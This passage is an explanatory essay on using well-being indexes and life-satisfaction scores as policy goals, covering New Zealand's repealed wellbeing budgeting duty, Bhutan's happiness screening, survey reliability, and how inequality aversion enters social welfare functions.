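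The report sorts methods of setting weights into two broad groups: deriving them from the data and choosing them openly on ethical grounds. Statisticians can derive weights from the data by, for instance, finding which indicators rise and fall together. But a correlation between indicators doesn't show how much either of them matters, so these weights involve an unstated value judgment even though they look neutral. Among the openly chosen weights, equal weights, which the UN's own Human Development Index uses, are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Weights from experts or public consultations may have more legitimacy, but they depend on how the organisers phrase the questions and whom they invite. Researchers can also infer weights from people's preferences, using either the choices they make or how strongly each part of life predicts their life satisfaction. If losing a job lowered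 life satisfaction twice as much as a bad illness did, it would get twice the weight. This ties the index to what people care about, but any flaws in the satisfaction data also affect the weights.

Bhutan settled these questions by weighting its domains equally and holding a national consultation, but UN member states have yet to settle them. Informal talks began on 7 May 2026, when the experts presented their report. Spain, one of the countries leading the talks, then invited written contributions, and more than 160 arrived by late August. A summary paper went to member states on 4 September. According to the United Nations' log of the process (2026), some contributors want no headline number, others a few, and others a single composite index. The talks are scheduled to resume on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with consultations on particular themes and then negotiations over a General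 Assembly resolution.

### Indexes and dashboards as goals for software

A program can maximize Bhutan's index as it stands, because the index gives every outcome a score. It would follow the formula more literally than a planner would. With a fixed budget, it would first spend money on people just under the 66 percent cutoff, since moving them over it is the cheapest way to raise the total. It could also take conditions away from someone at 80 percent and spend the savings elsewhere, because the index would not fall unless that person dropped below the cutoff. The Better Life Index provides a different goal for every user, so someone would have to choose whose ratings to use or how to average them.

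With a dashboard, a program can rank one policy above another only if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. If two policies differed on all 31 indicators, and each difference were independent and equally likely to favour either policy, the chance that one or the other would be better on every indicator would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so the real chance is higher, but most choices would still involve gains on some indicators and losses on others. Setting a minimum for each indicator would rule out some policies, but officials would still have to weigh gains against losses to choose among the rest.

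If a ministry skipped this step and asked the software for the best policy given all 31 figures, the software would still have to choose between, say, a programme that adds a month of healthy life and one that makes people less lonely. Its choices would imply relative weights for health and loneliness that no official had approved.

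## What happened when governments adopted well-being goals?

New Zealand's government tried to do this weighing openly in its annual budget. It started from the Living Standards Framework, which the New Zealand Treasury set up in 2011 under a government led by the centre-right National Party. According to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, an opinion piece lamenting how the experiment ended, the Treasury wanted to measure how budgets affect the well-being of present and future generations. The framework tracks four stocks of "capital": natural, human, social, and financial and physical combined. It also includes indicators of current well-being, some from the OECD and some specific to New Zealand.

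### New Zealand's well-being budgets

Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government presented its first Wellbeing Budget in May 2019. The cabinet first chose a few priorities, notably mental health and child well-being, and used the framework's indicators to see where New Zealanders were doing badly. Ministers who wanted new money then had to explain which parts of the framework their proposals would affect, and for whom. The indicators influenced which problems ministers considered, but the cabinet decided what to fund on the Treasury's advice, without a formula for ranking proposals.

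New Zealand earmarked about NZ$26 billion over four years for well-being, according to Waatea News. That number doesn't show how much changed, because almost any health or school spending could count as well-being spending, and the government would have paid for a lot of it anyway.

Parliament then wrote the practice into law with the *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020*. The finance minister had to state the well-being objectives that would guide each budget and explain how they would support long-term well-being. The fiscal strategy report that accompanies the budget had to explain how those objectives had guided budget decisions. The Treasury had to report on the state of well-being by the end of 2022 and then at least every four years, using indicators it chose itself.

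Parliament set no target for any indicator and no penalty for a bad result. A government could choose almost any objectives, provided they related to social, economic, environmental and cultural well-being. In the first section's terms, this was monitoring plus a duty to explain.

The law also lacked bipartisan support. The National Party and the libertarian ACT Party opposed the bill as gesture politics, according to The Hugo Group, a consultancy that tracked it. When the Treasury consulted the public in 2018, most respondents had supported the duty, but many had warned that it would need bipartisan support to last.

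### The repeal

National and ACT took office in late 2023, in coalition with the nationalist New Zealand First, and had to write their first budget while the duty was still law. They complied by relabelling their overall policy goals, which the 2024 budget documents listed and described as "also the Government's wellbeing objectives". (This disproves Waatea News's claim that the word "wellbeing" had by then vanished from all government communications.) The content of the objectives had therefore changed two years before the law did.

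Nicola Willis, the finance minister, introduced a bill in May 2025 to remove the duty. In *Increased Transparency For Government Accounts*, she objected that the previous government had thought itself the first to care about its citizens' well-being. She argued that governments improve people's lives through a stronger economy and better public services, and she wanted Treasury staff to give economic and financial advice instead of writing reports on "whether people have friends and whether their life has meaning and purpose". When the bill passed, she dismissed the reporting as "hazy feel-good ideas", according to Inside Government's *New fiscal accountability legislation passed in Parliament* (2026).

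In the *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), Treasury officials argued that the well-being objectives duplicated the policy goals ministers already had to publish, and that readers couldn't tell what each list was for. They also argued that the well-being report overlapped with other departments' work, such as the education ministry's research on schooling. They compared removing the duty with tightening it, for example by defining well-being or by requiring outcomes for which a government could be held to account. They gave each option a plus or a minus on four criteria, with transparency counted double.

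| Criterion | Remove the duty | Tighten the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (double weight) | + | + |
| Consistency over time | − | + |
| Flexibility for governments | + | − |
| Durability | + | − |

If each sign is worth one point, removal wins 3 to 1, but without the last row, durability, the two options tie at 2. Durability also overlaps with flexibility. The Treasury doubted that a tighter duty would last because it thought later governments would dislike the constraint and repeal it. The plus for transparency is debatable too, because officials reasoned that one list of priorities is clearer than two but conceded elsewhere in the document that the public might get less detail.

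The Treasury consulted only other public bodies before it recommended removal, because the minister wanted the law passed within the parliamentary term. The Treasury's own quality panel judged that this did not meet the standard for consultation. The public commented later, before a parliamentary committee.

Most of the objections there were about losing information. The New Zealand Council of Trade Unions (NZCTU, 2025) argued in *Public Finance Amendment Bill* that public finance law already pushes governments towards accounting targets, such as a ratio of debt to GDP, and that the well-being duty kept the purpose of spending in view. It said a regular report would help voters judge, for instance, whether a surplus was worth more than extra spending on housing. Sudden and Campbell (2025), writing for a council of Christian social services in *Public Finance Amendment Bill*, warned that the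 effects of spending on Māori, Pasifika, disabled and low-income people would become harder to see. According to Edwards (2025), in *Select committee considers wellbeing and orthodox economics*, some critics went further and claimed that governments would have no way of knowing whether their policies did any good.

That last claim is too strong. The unions themselves acknowledged that some of the report's data was available from other departments, and the Treasury can keep using the Living Standards Framework, which is older than the duty. But New Zealand loses a regular report on overall well-being by officials who don't need a minister's approval for its contents. It got only one, in 2022, and the second was due by the end of 2026.

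The *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* received assent on 2 April 2026 and took effect on 1 July, exactly six years after the duty came into force. New Zealand First was part of the government both times.

The general election of 7 November 2026 has not changed this. ETV Bharat's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) reports that the outgoing coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, while Labour and its allies won 58. The other seven went to Opportunity, a centrist party that had never held seats before. Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power* lists the five commitments Opportunity demands in return for its support, on subjects such as competition law, lobbying and bottom trawling, and none concerns well-being objectives. Willis lost her place in Parliament. On 1 December the parties were still negotiating, and Māori leaders were urging Labour to form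 a government with New Zealand First, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*. Until a new government takes over, the old one stays on as a caretaker and generally puts off significant decisions. Any future government could publish well-being objectives without a new law, and it would need only a majority in the single-chamber parliament to restore the duty.

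### Did the goals change what New Zealand spent?

Derek Gill, a public management researcher, concluded in 2024 that well-being budgeting had made no "appreciable practical difference" to the major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. The Treasury quotes him in its case for repeal.

This is one analyst's judgment, quoted by officials whose minister had already asked for a bill on fiscal discipline. The judgment is also hard to test. The pandemic reached New Zealand less than a year after the first Wellbeing Budget and overwhelmed ordinary spending plans, and nobody can observe the budgets the same ministers would have written without the framework. A government that cares about mental health may both adopt a well-being framework and spend more on mental health, without the framework causing the spending.

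Still, Gill's conclusion fits the way the system worked. Most of a budget pays for things that earlier governments promised, such as pensions, hospitals and schools, while the bidding process covered mainly new money. And since ministers chose the priorities and judged the bids, the framework could hardly have led them to fund things they didn't want to fund. Supporters can fairly reply that a duty to explain needs more than six years and more than one report to have an effect, but their case then rests on what the duty might have done.

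### Bhutan's screening and its turn to growth

Bhutan gave its measure more power over decisions. The 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for Gross National Happiness, and the planning commission took the name Gross National Happiness Commission. The commission screened draft policies with a questionnaire separate from the national index. A group of officials scored each draft on 22 subjects, including equity, corruption, water and air pollution, family life and stress. A score of 1 meant a harmful effect, 2 an uncertain one, 3 no real effect and 4 a beneficial one.

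Each draft policy was scored on 22 criteria, with up to 4 points for each, and needed 66 of the 88 points to pass. A score of 3 meant no effect, so a policy that changed nothing would just pass. A policy's benefits therefore had to at least make up for its harms. But this rule applied only to the total, so a policy that polluted rivers could pass if it did enough for jobs and culture. A minimum score for each criterion would have prevented this.

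The best-known case concerns the World Trade Organization, which Bhutan had applied to join in 1999. Supporters of the screening say that 19 of 24 officials favoured joining at first, but that 19 opposed it after working through the questions, and Bhutan did not join.

The story shows that a checklist can change minds, but it's weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scores were officials' guesses about the future and the procedure didn't test them. The checklist probably changed what the officials were thinking about. Someone who starts with exports and then has to consider family life, stress and traditional culture will find more reasons to hesitate, and a different list might have produced a different vote.

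In the 2020s many Bhutanese left the country, often young, educated people who went to Australia to study and work. Press reports in 2024 put the share who had left at about 9 percent of the population. Yet the national index rose between 2015 and 2022. Both can be true, partly because much of the emigration came after the last survey and partly because the index covers only people who still live in Bhutan. If 9 in every 100 people left, and all of them were below the cutoff for being happy and had average scores for that group, the 2022 index would rise from 0.78 to about 0.80 although nobody's life in Bhutan had improved. If they were all above the cutoff, it would fall to about 0.76. Either way, the index would not measure how emigration affected the people who left.

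Bhutan's government responded by putting growth first. When he first became prime minister in 2013, Tshering Tobgay was already complaining that his predecessors talked too much about happiness and delivered too little. A civil service reorganisation in 2022 abolished the Gross National Happiness Commission and gave its planning work to other offices. Tobgay returned to power in 2024, and the government now plans to multiply national output tenfold over the coming decades.

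Some analysts say that this plan has displaced the happiness goal. Its pursuit of growth can also be read as serving that goal, because living standards are one of the index's nine domains and young people leave for lack of well-paid jobs. Both readings fit the plan as written, but they would lead to different decisions about a profitable project that harms a forest or takes up people's evenings, which is the kind of conflict the screening was meant to reveal. Unlike New Zealand, which repealed its duty, Bhutan changed its policy while keeping the original goal in its constitution.

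### Britain, Wales and Scotland

The British government has mostly limited itself to measuring well-being. David Cameron asked the national statistics office to do so in 2010, and the office has asked large samples the life satisfaction question ever since. The Treasury's WELLBY value lets officials use such data in appraisals, but no law requires ministers to state well-being objectives for a budget. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which collected evidence for policymakers, closed in 2024 for lack of money.

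Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 gives public bodies seven national goals and requires them to set objectives and take reasonable steps to meet those objectives. A commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, which the public bodies must follow unless they have good reason not to.

In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, although a planning inspector had recommended it. Supporters often credit the Act, which the commissioner had used to argue against the road. But Drakeford gave the cost as one reason, and said he would have refused the scheme on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The Act may have strengthened his position, though a first minister with the same views could have refused without it. The Act also has limited legal force. When parents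 tried to use it against a school closure, a judge found its duties too general and aspirational for them to enforce in court.

Scotland has had a National Performance Framework, a set of outcomes for the whole country, since 2007, and ministers have had a legal duty to set such outcomes since 2015. A Scottish Parliament committee examined the framework in 2022 and wanted it to influence funding decisions more explicitly. The committee wanted the framework to succeed, and its criticism was similar to Gill's complaint about New Zealand.

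### Who can change the target, and how fast?

These cases are relevant to who would control software that a government built to pursue its well-being goals. New Zealand's target could change at several levels, and only one of these changes required a new law.

| What changed | Who could change it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| The legal duty to state objectives | A majority in Parliament | About ten months from bill to assent, then three until it took effect |
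| The content of the objectives | The finance minister | One budget |
| The indicators in the well-being report | Treasury officials | Up to four years, with the next report |
| The government's main measure of its deficit | The government | One economic update |

The last row comes from the unions' submission. In late 2024 the government began judging its finances by a new version of the operating balance that excludes the state accident insurance scheme. The new measure is forecast to return to surplus by the end of the forecast period, while the old one stays in deficit throughout. A government could still replace a fiscal target between budgets, even though such targets have decades of law behind them.

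Software would be quicker to change than any of these. Suppose the Treasury had used a program to rank budget bids by their predicted effect on the well-being objectives. Ministers could have redirected it in 2024 by relabelling their goals, and nobody would have had grounds under the law to object. An administrator could also change the weights in an afternoon, without a bill or a committee hearing. Changing an indicator that staff only monitor alters a report, but changing one that the program maximizes could alter every ranking from the next morning, and the people affected may have no document showing what changed.

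The opposite failure is also possible, because a model trained to predict the old objectives keeps ranking by them until somebody retrains it, whatever voters have decided since. National and ACT won an election, and their supporters were entitled to a budget with different priorities, so making the target as hard to change as possible is a poor remedy.

A better safeguard is to make changes visible, as the Act that ended New Zealand's well-being duty does for fiscal measures. The Act lets a government replace the standard measures of spending, revenue, balance, debt and net worth with similar ones of its own. But the government must explain how each substitute resembles the original and keep publishing projections for the measures it has stopped using. The same rule for a ranking program would require the ministry to keep reporting how the program's choices score on the target it abandoned.

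## How reliable are the survey scores?

Reporting on an abandoned target is useful only if readers can trust the numbers behind it. Life satisfaction has no natural unit, a score of 7 is a personal judgment rather than an instrument reading, and many economists have doubted that averaging such scores is meaningful. The scores have held up better than those doubts would suggest, but some uses require much greater reliability than others.

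### What the scores predict

The simplest way to check reliability is to ask people the same question twice. In 2005 the economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.59 between their first and second life satisfaction answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Measures of income and education are more reliable by this test. Krueger and Schkade still thought the life satisfaction answers were good enough for most research, especially for comparing group averages, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. A single person's answer is a poor guide to how that person is doing.

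The scores can also be checked against what people do later. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed the same people for years. The data covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*. People who gave low ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood afterwards, or to end up in hospital. A single rating predicted these outcomes better than a set of social and economic facts about the person. Studies collected in the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) also link life satisfaction and related feelings to later health, work and voting.

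Kaiser and Oswald found that the relationship between ratings and later actions was close to a straight line, so each step down the scale went with roughly the same rise in the chance of leaving. This indirect evidence suggests that people treat the steps as about equal. But the line could also be straight if the bottom steps stood for smaller changes in feeling and people reacted more strongly to each change there. Kaiser has said that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in low- and middle-income countries.

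Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) provides more direct evidence, from asking people what they had meant by their scores. The current version of the paper reports an April 2026 survey of 1,127 American and British adults. After rating their life satisfaction, respondents moved sliders along a line, one for each possible score, until the distances between them matched the scale they had in mind when they answered. The sliders started at random positions so that leaving them alone would not look like choosing equal steps.

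Kaiser and Lepinteur then took the ten gaps between neighbouring scores and calculated

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest standard deviation the gaps could have}}.$$

$C$ is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if the whole scale lies between two neighbouring scores. About 36 percent of respondents said they had meant the steps to be equal, and the average $C$ was 0.17, a modest but visible departure. A respondent for whom 6, 7 and 8 all meant the same thing, with the other eight steps equal, would score 0.17. Other methods gave similar or lower values in most cases. In one of them, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height, which showed how much height each step stood for.

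### Respacing the scale

A score of 8 shows that someone feels better than they would at 7, but not by how much. If the answers reveal only this order, any renumbering that keeps the order is as legitimate as the original, and the averages depend on the numbering. The economists Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that unequal steps between scores could overturn most of what happiness researchers believe.

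The two groups in this example are invented. The last column rescales the answers so that each step above 6 is half as large as each step below 6, with the ends still at 0 and 10. A 4 then counts as 5, a 6 as 7.5 and a 9 as about 9.4.

| Group | Answers | Average with equal steps | Average with smaller steps above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone answers 6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| B | Half answer 4, half answer 9 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

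Group B is ahead on the usual scale and behind on the other, although nobody has changed their answer. The order can flip because some people in B answered lower than everyone in A and others answered higher, so the result depends on how large the gap down to 4 is relative to the gap up to 9. If half of group B had answered 6 and half 9, no renumbering could have put B behind.

Bond and Lang reasoned that, in large samples, the happiness of real groups nearly always overlaps in a way that prevents ranking their averages without further assumptions. In a companion paper with the same title, they re-examined nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, the dip in happiness in middle age, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. None of them held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed in the population. Bond also pointed out, in an interview with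 Purdue University (2019), that people who choose the same category can differ in how strongly they feel. This problem seems minor for life satisfaction, since Kaiser and Lepinteur got nearly identical results from a continuous scale.

The main reply is that treating every renumbering as equally likely is too pessimistic. *A Happy Probability* (2024) treats the scores' closeness to equal steps as a matter of degree, rather than classing the scores as either exact quantities or mere rankings. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals and calculated the smallest $C$ that would reverse each estimate's sign. About 60 percent of the estimates could flip if any respacing was allowed, and 25 percent could flip if $C$ stayed at the levels their respondents showed. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, those that were statistically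 significant at the 5 percent level almost never flipped under such mild respacing. Results from scales for trust and attitudes to risk, which economists use with less worry, were easier to reverse than results from the well-being scales.

Many published findings therefore hold up, but the comparison in the table does not. The respacing in that example has a $C$ of only 0.10, and a $C$ half as large would erase B's lead, so a half-point gap between a uniform group and a polarized one isn't reliable.

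The sizes of effects are much less robust than their direction. Using over a million Gallup interviews, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, for someone on the median income of $54,000. The estimate was about $226,000 a year with equal steps between scale points, but ranged from $186,000 to $312,000 with mildly unequal steps. That range is acceptable for someone who only wants to know whether a programme helped. But cost-benefit analysis in WELLBYs, and any program that maximizes them, has to compare a job for one person with money or treatment for another, and those exchange rates change most when the steps are respaced.

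### Question order

Survey answers also depend on the questions that come before them. When the polling company Gallup began interviewing about 1,000 Americans a day in January 2008, it asked Cantril's ladder question immediately after questions about politics. In January 2009 it dropped the political questions for a random half of the sample. The economist Angus Deaton's *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012) found that people who still heard the political questions rated their lives about 0.6 points lower. In April 2009 Gallup inserted a question about satisfaction with personal life between the political questions and the ladder question, and the difference fell below 0.1.

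An effect of 0.6 points is very large for a national average. Unemployed people scored about 0.8 points below people in full-time work, so three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much. Deaton also calculated that the recession would be expected to lower the average by 0.04 points through unemployment, with an extra five people in 100 out of work and each scoring 0.8 points lower, and by another 0.02 through a 5 percent fall in income. The total, 0.06 points, is a tenth of the effect of the political questions.

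The uncorrected figures could have misled policymakers, because they showed Americans rating their lives better by the spring of 2009 than before the crisis, while unemployment was still rising. Deaton's corrected average fell slightly, from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. Even the corrected figures followed the stock market more closely than jobs or incomes, and he concluded that measures this sensitive to passing news "pick up the circuses but miss the bread". He trusted them more for comparing groups, such as the sick and the healthy, than for tracking a country from month to month.

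To prevent accidents like Gallup's, the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends that statistical offices ask, word for word, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. The question should ideally come straight after the basic questions about age and household, and never just after questions about health, money or anything upsetting. The OECD also advises offices to publish the spread of answers and the share of people at 4 or below, as well as the average.

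These rules cover what the interviewer asks, but they can't control what a person was doing a minute earlier. If the French employment service from the first section put the question on its own website, users would answer it just after seeing the vacancies that the software had chosen. A ranking with more long shots might lower the scores for the same reason that politics did, without making anybody's life worse. Random assignment wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two groups really did see different rankings. A separate survey some days later would be safer, and would make it harder for the operator to time the question to get higher scores.

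### Differences between people and countries

WELLBYs depend on the steps being equal and on a point meaning the same for everybody. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, a point must also mean the same at different times. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the spacing people used was only weakly related to characteristics such as education and ethnicity, which explained less than 6 percent of the variation in $C$. But their task fixed both ends of the line, so it could not show whether one person's 10 is a better life than another's.

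People in different countries seem to rate their lives by different standards. In a 2014 study by Viola Angelini and colleagues, people over 50 in ten European countries rated their own lives and the lives of invented people in short descriptions. The ratings of the invented people showed how strict or generous each country's respondents were. Adjusting for this removed a large part of the differences between countries and changed their ranking. The method assumes that people judge an invented person's life by the same standard as their own, which nobody can fully check.

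Even the choice between two standard questions, the Cantril ladder and life satisfaction, affects the answers. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, analysed what 1,581 British adults wrote about the ladder question, whose results the *World Happiness Report* publishes. The image of a ladder made them think of power and money, so a country's ladder score and its life satisfaction score are not interchangeable.

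These differences in how people use the scale are mostly harmless in a randomized trial, because strict and generous graders end up in both groups in about equal numbers. They do matter when a program uses the scores to decide who gets help. For example, two job seekers might benefit equally from a counsellor, but one uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and the other never goes below 3 or above 7. The same improvement would raise the first person's score by 1 point and the second's by 0.4. Software that allocates counselling by predicted gains in life satisfaction would therefore choose the first.

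### Adaptation

Scores often drift back after good or bad events. In a 2008 study, Andrew Clark and colleagues followed Germans through twenty years of surveys and could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child or a layoff. But men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of getting used to it. The Swedish lottery winners in the study that the British Treasury set aside also kept some of the gain in their scores in the long run. Deaton adds that everyday feelings adapt more fully to circumstances than people's evaluations of their lives do.

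When a score returns to its old level, the person may really feel as they did before, in which case the gain was short-lived and a WELLBY calculation rightly stops counting it. Or the person's standards may have risen, so that they now give a better life the same 7, and the gain continues without appearing in the score. The answers alone can't show which has happened. Because of cases like the bad housing in the first section, Deaton sides with Amartya Sen and argues that governments should not base policy on a measure that is subject to adaptation. He also points out that researchers can test how far any given measure adapts.

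Flat national averages are weak evidence of adaptation. *Well-Being During Recession in the UK* shows that British scores stayed close to 7 from 2005 to 2010, through the country's longest recession on record. Deaton's arithmetic suggests that the average may have held steady because most people kept their jobs.

Because people adapt, a software system's measured benefit depends on when the survey is done. Suppose a new system raises users' life satisfaction by 0.4 points at first, and the gain halves every six months. A survey after two months would show a gain of 0.32 points, and one after two years would show 0.025. The total benefit is about 0.29 WELLBYs per person. An evaluator who assumed that the early result would last ten years would estimate more than ten times that benefit. One who looked only at the late result would probably find no effect.

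### How many people a trial needs

Small effects are hard to find because people's scores differ so much to begin with. Deaton reports that the average of 1,000 Gallup interviews has a standard error of slightly more than 0.06, which implies a standard deviation between people of about 2 points. Suppose an operator randomly gives half its users a new system and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of $\delta$ points, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is

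$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is about 25,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| True effect on life satisfaction | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 250 |
| 0.2 points | 1,600 |
| 0.1 points | 6,300 |
| 0.05 points | 25,000 |
| 0.025 points | 100,000 |

The effect of one piece of software will usually belong near the bottom of the table, because it affects a small part of most people's lives. If a better ranking of vacancies got three more of every 100 job seekers into work, a very good result, and each gained the 0.8 points that separate the employed from the unemployed in Deaton's data, the average score would rise by 0.024 points. A gain of 0.025 points for a million users over a year would still amount to 25,000 WELLBYs, worth £325 million at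 the British Treasury's rate, but a trial with 10,000 people in each group would most likely fail to detect it.

Asking everyone the question before the trial as well as after reduces the number of users needed. If the two answers correlated at 0.59, as they did in Krueger and Schkade's interviews two weeks apart, the number would fall from 25,000 to about 16,000, though the correlation over six months is probably lower. If only one user in five answers the survey, the operator has to enrol five times as many. And if the people who gave up on the website are also the ones who ignore the survey, the results will be wrong however many users take part.

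Smaller trials miss many real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. With 2,500 people in each group, a true gain of 0.05 points would reach statistical significance about one time in seven. When it did, the estimate would be at least 0.11, more than double the true gain. An operator that tested many versions and kept only the significant winners would therefore overestimate its gains, some of which would be false positives.

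The same numbers make life satisfaction less effective as a limit. A rule that blocks a new ranking only after a significant fall in users' scores would let through most slightly harmful rankings, and more of them in smaller trials. The rule must instead require the operator to show that any loss is smaller than an agreed margin. With a margin of 0.05 points, this again takes about 25,000 people in each group, and the same number of long-term unemployed people if the rule protects them separately.

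The scores are even less useful for judging what a system did for one user. If a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2 were as repeatable as Krueger and Schkade's question, the change in one person's answer over two weeks would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A user who goes from 5 to 7 after two weeks with a new system may have benefited from it or just answered on a better day.

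An operator could get a clearer signal by measuring an outcome that the software affects more directly. The OECD's list includes a question about job satisfaction, which a better ranking of vacancies should affect more than satisfaction with life as a whole. But only people with jobs can answer it, and it would miss effects that life satisfaction was meant to include, such as a long commute that leaves someone less time with their children.

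## How should people's scores be added together?

Even if every score were exact, someone would still have to decide how to combine them. The WELLBY adds them up, which gives no priority to people with low scores, although many people think they should have it. Economists express such a preference in a social welfare function, a formula that combines every individual's well-being into one value for society. Any program that allocates training places by predicted well-being uses a social welfare function, even if its builders only averaged the scores.

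### From a plain sum to the worst off

The isoelastic function covers a wide range of views with one parameter. If $U_i$ is the life satisfaction of person $i$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i^{1-\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the inequality aversion. An extra point for someone at score $U$ adds roughly $U^{-\alpha}$ to the total, so the higher $\alpha$ is, the faster the value of a point falls as people become more satisfied. (At $\alpha = 1$ the formula would divide by zero, and economists add up logarithms instead.)

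At $\alpha = 0$, every point counts the same and $S$ is a plain sum, which was Jeremy Bentham's view. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula adds up the square roots of people's scores. In the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the worst-off person's score matters, a position that Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, attribute to John Rawls.

Suppose one programme raises 100 people from 8 to 9, and another, at the same cost, raises 80 people from 2 to 3. On a plain sum the first wins by 100 points to 80. On square roots it loses:

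$$100 \times (\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{8}) = 17.2, \qquad 80 \times (\sqrt{3} - \sqrt{2}) = 25.4.$$

The order flips at an $\alpha$ of about 0.18, so a mild preference for the worse off is enough to reverse it. Higher values soon become very demanding.

| Inequality aversion $\alpha$ | People who must go from 8 to 9 to match one person going from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 12 |
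| 5 | about 550 |
| Infinity | No number is enough |

The parameter $\alpha$ also determines how much average satisfaction a society should give up for equality. If half the population is at 4 and half at 9, the average is 6.5. When we add the square roots of people's scores ($\alpha = 0.5$), this is as good as everyone being at 6.25. At $\alpha = 2$, it is only as good as everyone being at about 5.5.

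The weighted versions, unlike a plain sum, depend on where the scale starts. Some WELLBY users treat a score of 2 as no better than being dead. If they counted scores from there, the step from 2 to 3 would become a step from 0 to 1. Using square roots, one person making that step would then outweigh five people going from 8 to 9, instead of about two. Anyone below 2 would have a negative score, which has no real square root.

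People also dislike inequality for different reasons, which the isoelastic function doesn't separate. The New Economics Foundation's *Measuring wellbeing inequality* (2018), a paper for Britain's statistics office, lists several, including a dislike of large gaps as such and a special concern for people who are suffering. Someone who dislikes gaps may think it bad when the happiest people get happier, but the function always counts this as a gain. The function also favours giving a point to a person at 8 over a person at 9, a choice that may not matter to someone concerned about suffering. A limit suits that concern better than a weight does. For example, an employment service could reject any change that raises the share of its users at 4 or below.

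### Asking people for the weights

Layard and Oparina argue that science can't settle how much inequality aversion is right, but that political decisions should reflect what the public thinks. The polling company YouGov put their questions to 2,068 British adults in August 2025. Respondents rated their own lives, read how scores are spread across the country, then said how important it was to help someone up one step from each starting point. The step from 2 to 3 was fixed at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a value between 0 and 100.

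| Step | Median answer | Value from the formula with $\alpha = 0.48$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

In the formula, the logarithm of a step's value falls linearly as the logarithm of the starting score rises, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of that line. Layard and Oparina estimated $\alpha$ at 0.48, close to the square-root rule, by fitting the line to the seven free answers from each person. The fitted line matches the median answers at both ends of the scale but is up to ten points below them in the middle. In the example above, the median answers give 80 × 100 = 8,000 for the people at the bottom and 100 × 50 = 5,000 for those near the top.

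Many respondents found the task hard. The 21 percent who said the questions made no sense at all tended to give every step the same value, so their $\alpha$ was −0.10, in effect zero. The 27 percent who said the questions made complete sense had an $\alpha$ of 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that an $\alpha$ of 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality.

But parts of the design raise the measured aversion to inequality. Respondents could not give a higher step more than 100, and just before the question they read that people at 4 or below are often considered to be in distress or misery. If respondents don't see the steps as equal, some of the measured aversion reflects the scale rather than concern for fairness.

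The answer also depends on how the people asked rate their own lives. Those who rated their lives at 7 had an $\alpha$ of 0.53, while those at 10 had an $\alpha$ of only 0.14. A platform that took its weights from its most contented users would therefore give less priority to the unhappy.

### Asking people to gamble

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, had 300 British adults choose between whole lives. The researchers described five invented people, ranging from one who has a job they love, close family and daily sport to one who is too ill to work, always lonely and often short of money. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

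Respondents then acted as a policymaker choosing between two policies. The first gave everybody the same middling life. The second gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one, and respondents knew it would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The share who lost started at one in two and was lowered in stages, as far as one in a million, until the respondent accepted the second policy. Other gambles concerned a medical treatment for the respondent alone.

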